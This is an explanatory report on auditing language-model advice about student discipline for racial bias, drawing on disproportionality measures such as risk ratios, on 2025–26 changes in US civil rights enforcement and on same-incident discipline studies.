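# Auditing language model advice on student discipline with methods from school disproportionality research

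## How discipline decisions are made and where a model's advice enters

School discipline covers a school's rules for student conduct and how staff respond when a student breaks one. In the United States, responses range from a quiet word to expulsion, and schools give the heavier ones to some groups of students more often than to others. In Education Next's *Disproportionality in Student Discipline*, Nora Gordon, a public policy scholar at Georgetown University, cites the federal civil rights survey of schools for 2013–14, in which Black students made up 16 percent of enrolment and 40 percent of suspensions. Researchers have long tried to work out how much of such a gap comes from unequal treatment and how much from differences in behaviour.

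Teachers can now describe a student's behaviour to a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and ask what to do about it. The answer may vary with who the student appears to be, and an audit is a systematic test for that variation. Its designers have to know which decision the model is influencing, because a suspension comes at the end of several decisions, usually made by more than one person.

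### From conduct to sanction

An adult may see what a student does, hear about it later from another student, or miss it. An adult who learns of it decides whether it was horseplay or a fight, a joke or a threat. Many incidents end there, with a warning or a change of seat. A teacher who wants to take the incident further writes a referral, a report that sends the behaviour to an administrator for a decision. The administrator, typically a principal or assistant principal, reads the referral, perhaps talks to the student, looks up earlier incidents, and picks a response that the school's code of conduct allows.

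Some of those responses are exclusionary discipline, meaning sanctions that remove a student from class or school. For example, a three-day suspension for fighting is exclusionary, but a lunchtime detention is not. In the Associated Press report *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, Ma (2026) also counts transfers to alternative schools among the punishments that take students out of the classroom.

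How much discretion adults have depends on the infraction. Objective infractions, such as having a knife in a bag, depend on facts that other people can check, while subjective ones, such as using a disrespectful tone or the commonly cited "willful defiance", depend on an adult's judgement. Gordon describes a North Carolina study by Constance Lindsay and Cassandra Hart, who found that black students were less likely to face exclusionary discipline when they had black teachers than when they had white ones, even within the same school. The result was especially strong for defiance referrals. We would expect this pattern if interpretation matters most where the rule is vaguest, but it doesn't show which teachers interpreted the behaviour correctly.

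Bias can therefore enter when staff record behaviour as an infraction, and again when they decide how to punish it. As the Education Next article points out, researchers who work from school records see only the infraction that somebody wrote down, so the first step is mostly hidden from them. The school environment also affects how students behave, and even a perfect record of behaviour wouldn't show that effect. For example, a student who expects teachers to single him out may act differently from one who doesn't.

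### Where a model can enter

The earliest point at which a model's advice can enter is the referral, when a teacher asks it to turn rough notes on a bad lesson into a professional report. The wording determines what the student is accused of, even though the task looks clerical. If "he slammed his book down and swore" becomes "he displayed aggressive behaviour toward staff", the administrator reads about a more serious offence and may never see the original notes.

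A teacher may also ask a model for a behaviour plan, a written account of how staff will prevent a recurring behaviour and respond when it happens. MagicSchool, an AI assistant for teachers, offers a tool that suggests behaviour interventions, and Google Classroom had a shortcut that prompted Gemini for intervention strategies. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that Google switched the shortcut off for more testing after the outlet asked about a test in which plans differed depending on the racial association of students' names. Both companies said they could not reproduce that result. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by a non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, advises educators not to generate behaviour plans with AI, on the grounds that a good plan draws on many sources over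 a long period, while the model works only from what the teacher types.

A model's advice bears most directly on the sanction when an administrator pastes in the referral, perhaps with the code of conduct and the student's history, and asks what consequence would be appropriate. This requires no special product, since any general chatbot will attempt an answer.

The output of one of these uses can become input to another. A referral that a model drafted in September becomes part of the history that an administrator gives to a model in January. An auditor who tests only the January request, holding the referral text fixed, will miss any difference that the September drafting introduced.

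Details other than a name can also reveal a student's identity to the model. MagicSchool tells its users to leave out names and other identifying details, but a teacher who follows that instruction may still include a pronoun, a disability label or a quoted phrase in dialect. Each of these is an identity cue, a part of the text that signals the student's group.

About a third of teachers use AI at least weekly, according to a 2025 national survey by the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup that Chalkbeat cites. A separate survey by the research organisation RAND found that some teachers use it to develop goals for Individualized Education Programs, the formal plans that US schools write for students with disabilities, and to brainstorm ways of accommodating those students. Chalkbeat calls writing intervention plans a relatively common use. These figures describe teachers, not principals, and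 the weekly figure covers all uses of AI, including lesson planning. The share of suspensions that a model has influenced could therefore be tiny or considerable. This uncertainty makes total harm hard to estimate, but it matters much less for testing whether the advice is even-handed.

### Three questions an audit can ask

Three terms for group differences are easily confused. Disproportionality is a difference in how often schools discipline different groups, whatever its cause. For example, a school might suspend 12 percent of its boys and 5 percent of its girls. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group when the relevant facts are the same, as when two students skip the same class and the principal suspends one and warns the other because of their ethnicity. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or practice burdens one group more than others. For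 example, a school might give detention to anyone who is late five times, and most of the students punished might be Latino children who depend on one unreliable bus.

Auditors can test whether a model's advice differs between groups of students when the text it receives is the same, whether it differs when the conduct was the same, or whether the groups are punished at different rates. These tests can give different results, as a hypothetical incident shows.

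Two boys in the same seventh-grade class, one black and one white, each ignore two requests to put a phone away, mutter the same insult and walk out. The teacher writes that the black student "defied repeated directives, verbally abused staff and left without permission" and that the white student "got upset about his phone, said something rude and stepped out to cool off". The assistant principal gives both referrals to a model, which recommends a one-day suspension for the black student and a call home for the white student.

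To check whether race alone changes the advice, a tester takes the first referral, changes only the student's name or stated race, and submits each version many times. The tester then does the same with the second referral. If the model recommends suspension equally often for both versions of each referral, it would pass a test for disparate treatment.

The same-conduct question gets the opposite answer, because identical acts led to a suspension in one case and a phone call in the other. The difference came from the teacher's wording, and the model carried it through to the recommendation. A different model might have reduced the difference, for instance by asking what the student said before suggesting anything. It might also have increased it by taking loaded words at face value when a principal who knew the teacher would have discounted them.

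Comparing suspension rates requires data on the whole school. Suppose a school has 100 black and 100 white students, and teachers refer 20 of the black students and 10 of the white students, once each. The model recommends suspension in half the cases from each group, and the assistant principal always follows it. Ten black students and five white students are suspended, so the black suspension rate is twice the white rate, even though the model may have treated every referral alike. The cause might be a real difference in behaviour, closer watching of black students, or teachers not reporting white students for the same behaviour. The model's answers can't distinguish these explanations, because they cover only the cases that somebody chose to report.

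Equal suspension rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a school has equal numbers of black and white students, and teachers refer 10 black students and 20 white students for the same kinds of behaviour. The model recommends suspension for 60 percent of the black students referred and 30 percent of the white students. If the school follows this advice, it suspends six students from each group, and the suspension rates are equal. Yet a black student who is referred is twice as likely to be suspended as a white student referred for the same behaviour.

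The questions also require different evidence. A tester can answer the same-text question with only prompts and access to the model. The same-conduct question requires an account of the incident that does not depend on the teacher's wording, such as a video or a scripted case in which the researcher decides what the student did. To answer the question about rates, an auditor needs real school records and has to know whether staff followed the model's advice.

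### Federal civil rights law in late 2026

The law also distinguishes between treatment and impact, and US federal law on this distinction has changed quickly. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every public school district. Other statutes cover sex and disability, and special education has a separate rule based on risk ratios.

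For decades, agencies enforcing Title VI considered a policy's effects as well as its intent. If a neutral policy fell more heavily on one racial group, the institution had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a note for colleges by the law firm Nixon Peabody. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private plaintiffs could not sue under the rules against discriminatory effects, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Obama administration applied those rules to school discipline in a 2014 guidance letter, which the first Trump administration withdrew in 2018.

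President Trump signed Executive Orders 14280 and 14281 on April 23, 2025. The first, *Reinstating Commonsense School Discipline Policies* (2025), directed the Secretary of Education to issue new guidance on discipline and race, and endorsed basing discipline on student behaviour rather than racial statistics. The second made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) quoted that order in its December 10, 2025 rule removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Department of Education removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), a final rule effective July 24, 2026.

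The Education Department followed with guidance on discipline on August 18. Under it, schools discriminate if they "evaluate the racial outcomes of their discipline policies" and make decisions because of those outcomes, according to *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can't Factor Into Student Discipline* (Walsh, 2026). The guidance treats a neutral policy with mandatory punishments as lawful if the school enforces it evenhandedly and did not adopt it because of race. K-12 Dive notes that the letter does not have the force of regulation but indicates how the department will enforce the law. When it issued the guidance, the department also announced investigations of the Fayetteville, Arkansas, and Milwaukee districts over the use of race in discipline policy, according to *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm The Bruman Group.

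Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Department of Justice says that data on unequal outcomes can still help prove it. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions still have obligations under state civil rights law. The firm also expects court challenges to the July rule, partly because the department issued it without a public comment period.

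The U.S. Department of Education says the old rules allowed demographic data alone to establish a violation, and so pushed schools into racial balancing. The Bruman Group says the department's account simplifies the 2014 guidance, since investigators also had to ask whether a policy was essential to an educational goal and whether another practice could have met it. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, says in Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, that enforcement could suffer because intentional discrimination is harder to prove. Carolyn Gorman of the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute told Walsh that when discipline depends on anything besides a student's own behaviour, students find it harder to predict the consequences of their actions.

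The retreat from disparate impact makes evidence of disparate treatment more important. A federal Title VI complaint can no longer rest on unequal effects alone; it has to allege that someone treated students differently because of race. That is hard to establish from ordinary school records, because two real incidents seldom differ only in the student's race. With a language model, a tester can create matched cases by submitting the same referral hundreds of times and changing only the student's name. If the advice then varies between names by more than chance would produce, the cause is the name and whatever the model associates with it, not the student's behaviour.

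Such a result should interest both sides of the debate over disparate impact, since neither defends harsher advice for the same referral because of a student's race. It would not by itself prove that a school discriminated intentionally, as the staff may not have known that the tool behaved this way. The remedy is also less contentious than the remedy for unequal rates, because a developer who stops a student's name from changing the advice removes the influence of race. Adjusting the model until each group receives suspensions at the same rate would make the advice depend on race, and a school that did so would be making the kind of decision that the August letter calls discrimination. However, a district may still have to account for its rates in a state whose civil rights law covers disparate impact.

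## Risk ratios and other measures of group disparity

A district that has to account for its suspension rates must first choose how to compare them between groups. Several measures are in common use, and a gap in the same records can shrink by one measure and grow by another. All are calculated from four counts: the number of students in each of two groups, and the number the school disciplined in each group.

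### The formulas

In the formulas, a school suspends *a* of the *n* students in group A and *b* of the *m* students in group B. The table applies each formula to a school with 200 students in group A and 800 in group B. This school suspends 24 students from group A and 32 from group B in the first year, and 12 from each group in the second.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Year one | Year two |
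|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, group A | a/n | What share of group A did the school suspend? | 12% | 6% |
| Risk, group B | b/m | What share of group B did it suspend? | 4% | 1.5% |
| Risk ratio | (a/n) ÷ (b/m) | How many times as high is group A's risk? | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Risk difference | (a/n) − (b/m) | How many more suspended students per 100 does group A have? | 8 points | 4.5 points |
| Composition share | a/(a+b) | What share of the suspended students belong to group A? | 43% | 50% |
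| Odds ratio | [a/(n−a)] ÷ [b/(m−b)] | How do the odds of suspension compare? | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The two groups' risks are enough to calculate both the risk ratio and the risk difference, but the ratio alone doesn't show how large either risk is. The ratio is 3 at a school that suspends 12 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other, and also at a school that suspends 0.3 percent and 0.1 percent.

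Composition share means little without the group's share of enrolment. In the 2013–14 federal figures, black students made up 16 percent of enrolment and received 40 percent of suspensions. Dividing the second share by the first gives 2.5, but this compares black students with a student body that includes them. Comparing them with all other students, who made up 84 percent of enrolment and received 60 percent of suspensions, gives a ratio of 3.5. The first measure also has a maximum that depends on the group's size, so a group that makes up half of a school cannot score above 2 even if it receives every suspension.

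A composition share is easy to mistake for a risk. DREDF's *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color* (2026), a statement by a disability rights organisation, says that 81 percent of disabled public school students were physically restrained in 2021–22, which would be several million children. The figure is almost certainly the share of restrained students who had disabilities.

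The odds ratio divides one group's odds of suspension by another's, where a group's odds are the number of students suspended divided by the number not suspended. Researchers report it largely because logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it. It is close to the risk ratio when suspension is rare, as in the table, but not when suspension is common. If a school suspends 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 3.5. Reading that odds ratio as "three and a half times as likely" overstates the gap.

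### When the ratio rises and the difference falls

The gap in the table widened from 3.0 to 4.0 as a risk ratio but narrowed from 8 percentage points to 4.5 as a risk difference. The ratio rose because group A's risk fell by half while group B's fell by more than 60 percent. The difference shrank because group A's risk started higher and fell by 6 points, compared with 2.5 for group B. If the school had suspended group A at group B's rate, it would have suspended 8 of group A's students in year one instead of 24, and 3 in year two instead of 12. The number of excess suspensions in group A therefore fell from 16 to 9.

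Two people who both use ratios can disagree about the trend if one counts students who were suspended and the other counts students who were not. Suppose a principal reports the share of students who were never suspended. In year one, that share was 88 percent in group A and 96 percent in group B, a ratio of 0.92. In year two, it was 94 and 98.5 percent, a ratio of 0.95, which is closer to equality. Over the same period, the ratio of suspension rates rose from 3 to 4, which is further from equality. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting the opposite outcome only replaces the ratio with its reciprocal.

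The risk ratio describes how unevenly a school distributes suspensions, and the risk difference is closer to how many students the unevenness affects. We can't say that one measure is correct and the others are wrong, but publishing each group's risk lets readers check both the ratio and the difference.

These reversals occur in real records. *A Matter of Measurement* (Curran, 2020) used Maryland data to show that the choice of metric could change whether the gap between black and white students seemed to be closing or widening, and which districts and schools appeared to have large disparities. Maryland was a likely place to find this because suspensions were falling there. A report from the federal Institute of Education Sciences found that rates of exclusionary discipline declined for every subgroup in the state between 2009–10 and 2017–18, although disparities continued for black students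 and students with disabilities.

The choice of measure also had practical consequences in Maryland, where the education department monitored schools with a risk ratio and wanted the gaps it identified reduced by 2019–20 and eliminated by 2021–22, according to the William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on inequality among young people. A school like the one in the table would have moved further from that goal while halving the number of group A students it suspended.

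National trends depend less on the choice of measure. The federal Civil Rights Data Collection and its predecessors have counted suspended students by race since 1973. Out-of-school suspension rates rose between the 1970s and about 2010 and then declined. In the early decades, black students were two to four times as likely as white students to be suspended out of school, and the ratio climbed to almost 4 around the turn of the century. It kept rising until the last few years of a series that ends in 2017–18. American Indian and Alaska Native students show a similar but weaker pattern. The ratio for Hispanic students is much smaller and has changed little, and Asian and Pacific Islander students have lower rates than white students. Risk differences follow broadly the same long-run path. Some details are less certain because the government surveyed only a sample of districts in many years.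 A jump in 1976 may reflect a switch to surveying all of them.

### The comparison group and the unit of counting

Those national ratios compare each group with white students. The main alternative is to compare each group with all other students. A guide by OSPI, Washington State's education department, gives an example in which schools exclude 12.5 percent of Native American students, 7.3 percent of all other students and 5.6 percent of white students. The ratio for Native American students is about 1.7 compared with all other students and 2.2 compared with white students.

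White students provide the same reference point for every group, but a district may have too few of them for a reliable comparison. "All others" usually gives a larger comparison group, but its make-up varies with the group being studied and the district. It can also hide differences among the groups it combines. Lopez, Nabors and Jacobs, in *Using Quantitative Data to Identify and Address Inequities*, describe an imaginary district with 60,000 black, 20,000 Latino and 40,000 white students, where 2,000 students in each group received detention. White students have a risk of 5 percent, the same as everyone else combined, so their risk ratio is 1.0. Yet the risk is 10 percent for Latino students and about 3 percent for black students.

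Using all other students as the comparison group made the disparity look smaller in Washington's example, but it can also make a disparity look larger. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Using risk ratios as a method of calculating substantial racial and ethnic disproportionality rates* (2017), found that using this comparison group raised the odds of a school exceeding a threshold by a factor of 1.79. The effect depends on which other groups a school enrols and how often it suspends them.

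The ratio also depends on what is counted. The Washington guide lists three options: the percentage of students with at least one suspension or expulsion, the number of incidents per 100 students, and the average number of days lost. For example, two groups of 100 students might each have 10 suspended students, who receive 20 suspensions of three days each in the first group and 10 suspensions of one day each in the second. The ratio of the first group to the second is then 1 for students, 2 for incidents and 6 for days lost.

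Counting students shows how widely a school uses a sanction, while counting days comes closest to measuring lost teaching. Incident counts are sensitive to a few students with many incidents and to a few adults who write many reports, and a ratio based on them can be accurate without showing that concentration. Maryland Today's *How a Handful of K-12 Teachers Doubled Racial Gap in Disciplinary Referrals* describes research in which the black-white ratio for referrals was 3.4 across all teachers and about 1.6 without the 5 percent who referred most often.

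### The federal rule on significant disproportionality

In special education, a risk ratio can determine how a district spends federal money. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires states to check every year for large racial differences in which students their districts identify as disabled, where those students are taught, and how often schools discipline them. A 2016 regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Determining significant disproportionality*, sets the method.

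The state calculates a risk ratio for each of seven racial and ethnic groups in 14 categories, comparing the group with all other students in the district. Five of the categories cover discipline, only for students with disabilities. Four of these count in-school and out-of-school removals separately, each divided into removals of 10 days or fewer and removals of more than 10 days. The fifth counts all removals.

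Each state chooses the threshold above which a ratio is "significant", and the regulation requires only that the threshold be reasonable. The state also sets a minimum cell size, which is the number of students who must have experienced the outcome, and a minimum n-size, which is the number who must be in the group. Federal officials presume that a minimum cell size of up to 10 and a minimum n-size of up to 30 are reasonable. If a district's comparison group is too small, the state uses students from other groups statewide as the comparison instead. The state may wait to identify a district until it has exceeded the threshold for three years in a row, and may choose not to identify one that is making reasonable progress in lowering its ratio.

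A district that the state identifies must review its policies and set aside 15 percent of its main IDEA grant for early help to students. EdTrust's *Joint Comment opposing the Department's proposal to remove the Significant Disproportionality data collection* reports that 905 of 15,283 districts and similar agencies, about 6 percent, had to set aside this money in 2022.

Massachusetts has chosen a threshold of 3.0, an n-size of 20 and a review period of three consecutive years. In a memo to the state's districts, *Annual Significant Disproportionality Determinations Under Individuals with Disabilities Education Act*, Camacho (2026) announced that the minimum cell size would rise from 6 to 10 so that one or two students in a very small group would have less influence on the result. If the school in the table were a Massachusetts district and all its students had disabilities, its year-one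 ratio of exactly 3.0 would not exceed the threshold, but its year-two ratio would, even though it suspended far fewer students from both groups in year two.

The regulation was still in force in the autumn of 2026, but it may change. In July the Education Department announced plans to propose amendments in August, as K-12 Dive reported, but it doesn't appear to have published a proposal by early December. The duty to check for racial disparities comes from the act itself, so it would remain even without the regulation.

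The department has also proposed to stop collecting information from states on how they apply the rule, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Plans To Scale Back IDEA Data Collection* (2025). Education Week's *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (2025) reports that a coalition of education groups objected that the public would no longer be able to tell better practice from a change in method. The new cell size in Massachusetts is a change in method that could reduce the number of districts identified even if no school changes its discipline.

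Opponents of the regulation argue that its thresholds act as racial quotas. In *Feds in the Classroom II*, a brief for the conservative Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, Flanders and Vebber (2019) argue that a district at risk of losing control of part of its grant can protect itself by suspending fewer minority students, whatever those students did. They examined the ten largest districts in each state and found ratios above 4 for black students with disabilities in 29 states. They also cite a 1997 federal appeals court decision that struck down disciplinary quotas in Rockford. The court reasoned that such quotas entail "either systematically overpunishing the innocent or systematically underpunishing the guilty". The Education Department also raised the danger of quotas when it delayed the regulation in 2018, but a federal judge overturned the delay in 2019.

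Supporters reply that a threshold starts a review and doesn't limit how many students a school may suspend. Massachusetts tells its districts that identification is not a finding that they broke the law. EdTrust, an advocacy group for educational equity, made a broader version of this argument in *Ignoring Race Does Not Make School Discipline Race Neutral*, its response to the department's August letter on discipline. It called examining who gets suspended, and why, "basic accountability" and not preferential treatment.

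We think the reply answers the claim that the regulation imposes quotas, but not the concern about incentives. States judge a district's progress by the ratio, so a district has a reason to lower it by any means available, including lenience towards one group. Multi-year counts give the district time to look for better means. Whether districts respond by treating students differently is an empirical question that Flanders and Vebber's count can't settle. It uses a single year of data and shows only how many states have districts that might face this pressure.

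### Applying the measures to a model

Suppose that for a whole year a district's administrators submit every referral to a language model, and the district records whether the model recommended suspension. The same formulas apply, with recommendations in place of suspensions. The district must first decide whether to divide by enrolled students or by referrals. If each student has at most one referral, the two are connected:

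recommendations per enrolled student = referrals per enrolled student × recommendations per referral

The ratios multiply in the same way, so the ratio among enrolled students is the referral ratio times the ratio among referrals. An overall ratio of 2 could mean that teachers refer group A twice as often and the model recommends suspension equally often for both groups' referrals (2 × 1). It could also mean that teachers refer both groups equally often and the model recommends suspension twice as often for group A's referrals (1 × 2). Or teachers might refer group A four times as often, perhaps for less serious offences, while the model recommends suspension half as often for those referrals (4 × 0.5). In this third case, the model reduces a disparity that began with the teachers, even though the overall ratio is still 2.

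A ratio of 2 among enrolled students therefore means that group A's suspension rate will be twice group B's if staff follow the advice. It doesn't show whether the students' identity affected the model's advice. A ratio of 2 among referrals doesn't show this either, because the referrals may describe different conduct. To narrow down the explanation, researchers have to compare students reported for similar behaviour. Ratios from controlled prompts measure the effect of identity more directly.

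The ratio also does not show whether the model increases or reduces the disparity. The district would need to know what its administrators would have decided about the same referrals without the model. If their decisions would have produced a ratio of 3, a model with a ratio of 2 would narrow the relative gap.

Small numbers can make any of these ratios misleading. Suppose one school sends the model 15 referrals for group A and 60 for group B, and the model recommends suspension in 3 of group A's referrals and 6 of group B's. The risks are 20 and 10 percent, and the ratio is 2. With one fewer recommendation for group A, the ratio would be 1.3, and with one more it would be 2.7. A language model can give different answers to the same text, so a second run could produce either result.

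Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For a risk ratio, the usual 95 percent interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, plus or minus 1.96 times

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

where *n* and *m* are now numbers of referrals. In the example the interval runs from about 0.6 to 7, so the data are compatible with a model that is harsher to either group. With ten times as many referrals and the same percentages, it would run from about 1.3 to 3. Running the model repeatedly on the same 15 referrals would average out the variation in its answers, but it would not supply more incidents. Several referrals for the same student also carry less information than the formula assumes.

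Practical guides use simpler safeguards. The National Center for Pyramid Model Innovations' *Understanding Common Measures of Disproportionality*, a fact sheet for early childhood programmes, calls for at least 15 children in each group and advises a check for small numbers whenever a ratio exceeds 7. However, if small groups are excluded, a model's advice could disadvantage them for years without anyone calculating a ratio. Combining data from several schools or years is often better, provided that the model and the way staff use it haven't changed.

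When a model rarely recommends suspension, the risk ratio can be large even though the difference in rates is small. Suppose a model recommends suspension in 4 of 1,000 referrals for group A and 1 of 1,000 for group B. The ratio is 4, but the difference is 0.3 percentage points, or three extra recommendations per 1,000 referrals. For the same referrals, a second model recommends suspension 600 times for group A and 500 times for group B. Its ratio is 1.2, but the difference is 10 percentage points, or 100 extra recommendations per 1,000 referrals. A district that applied a risk ratio threshold of 3.0 would reject the first model and accept the second.

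The first model's ratio is also very uncertain, since it is based on five recommendations and its interval runs from below 0.5 to about 36. The tiny difference doesn't prove that the model treats the groups equally. If the model almost never recommends suspension, any unequal treatment is more likely to appear in its milder advice, such as whether it suggests a detention or a conversation, and an auditor who counts only suspensions will miss it.

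## Comparing students who are reported for similar behaviour

Conditional-on-behaviour comparisons compare outcomes between groups only among students recorded as having done similar things. Researchers use them to separate unequal punishment from unequal conduct. Some researchers use regression to adjust for students' recorded offences or adults' ratings of their behaviour. Others compare students disciplined for the same incident.

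### Adjusting for offences and behaviour ratings

A regression of this kind fits an equation such as

days suspended = a + b × black + c × behaviour + other terms

where "black" is 1 for a black student and 0 for a white one. The coefficient *b* estimates the gap between black and white students with the same score on the behaviour measure. It isolates unequal treatment only if the measure captures everything about the behaviour that would justify a different punishment, and does so equally well for both groups.

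*The Color of Discipline* (Skiba, Michael and colleagues, 2002) analysed a year of records for 11,001 students in the 19 middle schools of a large Midwestern city. Black students averaged 0.63 suspensions and white students 0.38, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. Adjusting for eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a rough measure of family income, reduced the gap only to 0.20. Adjusting for the number of referrals reduced it to 0.03. In both groups, about a third of referrals led to suspension, and the average suspension lasted a little over two days.

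The suspension gap in that city therefore began with referrals, which averaged 1.90 per black student and 1.09 per white student. To see whether black students had behaved worse, Skiba and colleagues compared the reasons staff gave for referrals. White students' referrals were more often for smoking, vandalism, obscene language and leaving without permission, while black students' were more often for disrespect, excessive noise, threats and loitering. They concluded that black students' referrals depended more on adults' judgement and were not for more serious offences. That evidence is fairly thin, since the reasons for referral accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation between the groups.

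Other researchers have adjusted for ratings of behaviour, with conflicting results. Rocque (2010), in *Office Discipline and Student Behavior*, adjusted for teachers' ratings of elementary school pupils and found that black pupils were still more likely to receive a referral. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Prior Problem Behavior Accounts for the Racial Gap in School Suspensions*, used a federal survey that followed a national sample of children from kindergarten to eighth grade. Once they adjusted for problem behaviour that teachers had reported in the early grades, the black-white gap in suspensions was no longer statistically significant. Huang (2020), in *Prior Problem Behaviors Do Not Account for the Racial Suspension Gap*, reanalysed the same survey and found that the gap persisted. Huang attributed the earlier result to how the original analysis had selected its sample.

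Owens and McLanahan (2020), in *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion*, measured behaviour near the start of schooling, using reports from both parents and teachers. They attributed 9 percent of the black-white gap to differences in behaviour, 21 percent to the schools that children attended, and 46 percent to different treatment and support of children who behaved similarly. The last figure comes from a statistical decomposition rather than direct observation of how children were treated, so it could include differences in behaviour that developed after the measurements. Gopalan and Nelson (2019), in *Understanding the Racial Discipline Gap in Schools*, used administrative records from Indiana. Differences between schools explained a good part of the gap, but a gap remained between black and white students with similar characteristics in the same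 school.

Behaviour ratings can mislead in either direction, and adjusting for a biased rating can hide bias. Suppose a teacher gives a black student 4 out of 5 for disruptiveness and a white student 2 for the same conduct. A regression that adjusts for the rating will compare the black student with a white student whose conduct merits a 4. If the school suspends both, the regression will show equal treatment, even though the black student's conduct merited only a 2.

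A fair but imprecise rating causes the reverse problem when the groups' behaviour differs. A kindergarten score can't capture everything a 13-year-old does, and any difference between the groups that it misses ends up in *b*, where it looks like unequal treatment. Wright's null result could reflect biased ratings, and Rocque's gap could reflect imprecise ones. Parents' reports help with bias because parents don't write the referrals, but parents may also judge their children by different standards.

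Researchers can compare students by offence code instead of using behaviour ratings, but each code can cover a wide range of behaviour. *Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2019) found that black students' suspensions in Louisiana were 0.43 days longer than white students' for the same type of offence. The gap fell to 0.10 days among students in the same school, grade and year, and to 0.04 days after further adjustment for family income, test scores, earlier suspensions and other characteristics. Even with these adjustments, "willful disobedience" could mean ignoring one instruction or disrupting a whole lesson.

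### Students disciplined for the same incident

A same-incident study replaces the behaviour measure in the regression with a separate constant for each incident. All the students in an incident share that constant, so the estimate comes only from differences between students in the same incident. The seriousness of the incident, the school's rules and the mood in the building that day cancel out. Incidents involving only one group don't contribute to the estimate.

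Three studies apply this design to large sets of records. Barrett and colleagues used data from Louisiana, which had no incident numbers and covered only suspended students. They therefore looked for days on which a school suspended exactly two students for fighting, one black and one white, and assumed the two had fought each other. Shi and Zhu, in *Equal Time for Equal Crime?*, had incident numbers for North Carolina from 2008 to 2018, and their records included referrals that did not end in suspension. Liu, Hayes and Gershenson (2021), in *From Referrals to Suspensions*, had similar data for two school years in a large urban district in California. For their main comparison with white students, they combined black, Hispanic and "other" students, many of them mixed-race, into one group.

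| Study | Incidents compared | Gap in chance of suspension | Gap in days suspended | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, Louisiana | 20,142 fights between a black and a white student | Not measurable, since both were suspended | 0.05 | Students with similar records who fight each other deserve equal punishment on average |
| Shi and Zhu, North Carolina | 49,233 incidents of all types involving one black and one white student | 0.4 points | 0.047 | Race is unrelated to unrecorded differences in what each student did |
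| Liu and colleagues, California | 2,544 incidents involving students of different races | 2 points | 0.045, not statistically significant | Groups took equal parts in the incident, after adjustment for earlier discipline |

A gap of 0.05 days amounts to an average of one extra day of suspension for every 20 fights. In Louisiana, the two students received suspensions of the same length in 79.6 percent of fights. The black student's suspension was longer in 11.2 percent and the white student's in 9.2 percent. Poor students also tended to receive longer suspensions than the better-off students they fought, though this result varied more with the method.

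The three gaps in days are almost the same, but they are very different as proportions of the white average. In the North Carolina pairs, schools suspended about 66 percent of the white students, and the average for all white students, counting those not suspended as zero, was two days. In the California incidents, the district suspended about 3 percent of white students, and the average was 0.06 days. The gap is therefore about 2 percent of the white average in North Carolina and more than 70 percent in California. Liu and colleagues describe their 2-point gap in the chance of suspension as a 67 percent increase, which is accurate but reflects the district's low suspension rate as much as its unequal treatment of students.

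The studies also differ on which groups are affected. Shi and Zhu found no gap between Hispanic and white students in the same incident, although black students received suspensions 0.03 days longer than Hispanic students. In California, the separate estimate for Hispanic students was 1.6 points and not statistically significant, so the result for the combined group doesn't establish a gap for Hispanic students alone. The California gap was almost entirely in high schools.

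Racial gaps in discipline are much smaller among students involved in the same incident than among students overall. Among referred students in North Carolina, black students' suspensions were 0.33 days longer than white students'. The gap was 0.06 days within the same school and year, and 0.047 days within the same incident. Most of the reduction came from comparing students within schools, which removes any effect of black students attending schools that suspend everyone for longer. A district might reasonably care about that effect, but a same-incident study can't detect it.

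Comparisons within schools also give most weight to racially mixed schools and none to fully segregated ones. Barrett and colleagues used a method without this problem to divide Louisiana's overall gap into differences within schools and differences between them. Differences within schools accounted for at least half of the gap in whether students were suspended, in kindergarten and from grade 5 onwards. Some earlier studies had attributed most of the gap to differences between schools.

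### Unequal parts and unequal records

Two students can take part in the same fight without being equally to blame. If black students started these fights more often, their longer suspensions might be fair, and if white students did, the estimates would be too small. Barrett and colleagues left out incidents in which the school gave one student a different offence code, such as assault. This removes some obvious aggressors, but it would also remove any case in which staff called a black student's punches assault and a white student's punches fighting.

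Liu and colleagues found broadly similar gaps across types of incident, including ones such as cutting class that seldom have an instigator, although their estimates for rarer offences were imprecise. As a different check, Shi and Zhu followed the same black student across several two-person incidents and measured how much longer that student's suspension was than the other student's. The difference was 0.069 days greater when the other student was white than when they were black. A student who always fights harder than his opponent would do so in both kinds of incident, so that tendency cancels out. The check would not account for a student who was more aggressive only towards white classmates.

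In North Carolina, the gap was 0.055 days for offences where district codes allow a wide range of punishments, but only 0.006 days for those with a narrow range, such as truancy and dress code violations. Shi and Zhu call these two classes "subjective" and "objective", but their subjective class includes fighting and assault with a weapon. The finding is therefore about discretion in choosing the punishment, rather than in deciding whether an infraction took place. It is also somewhat at odds with the California result, where the gap appeared in every type of referral.

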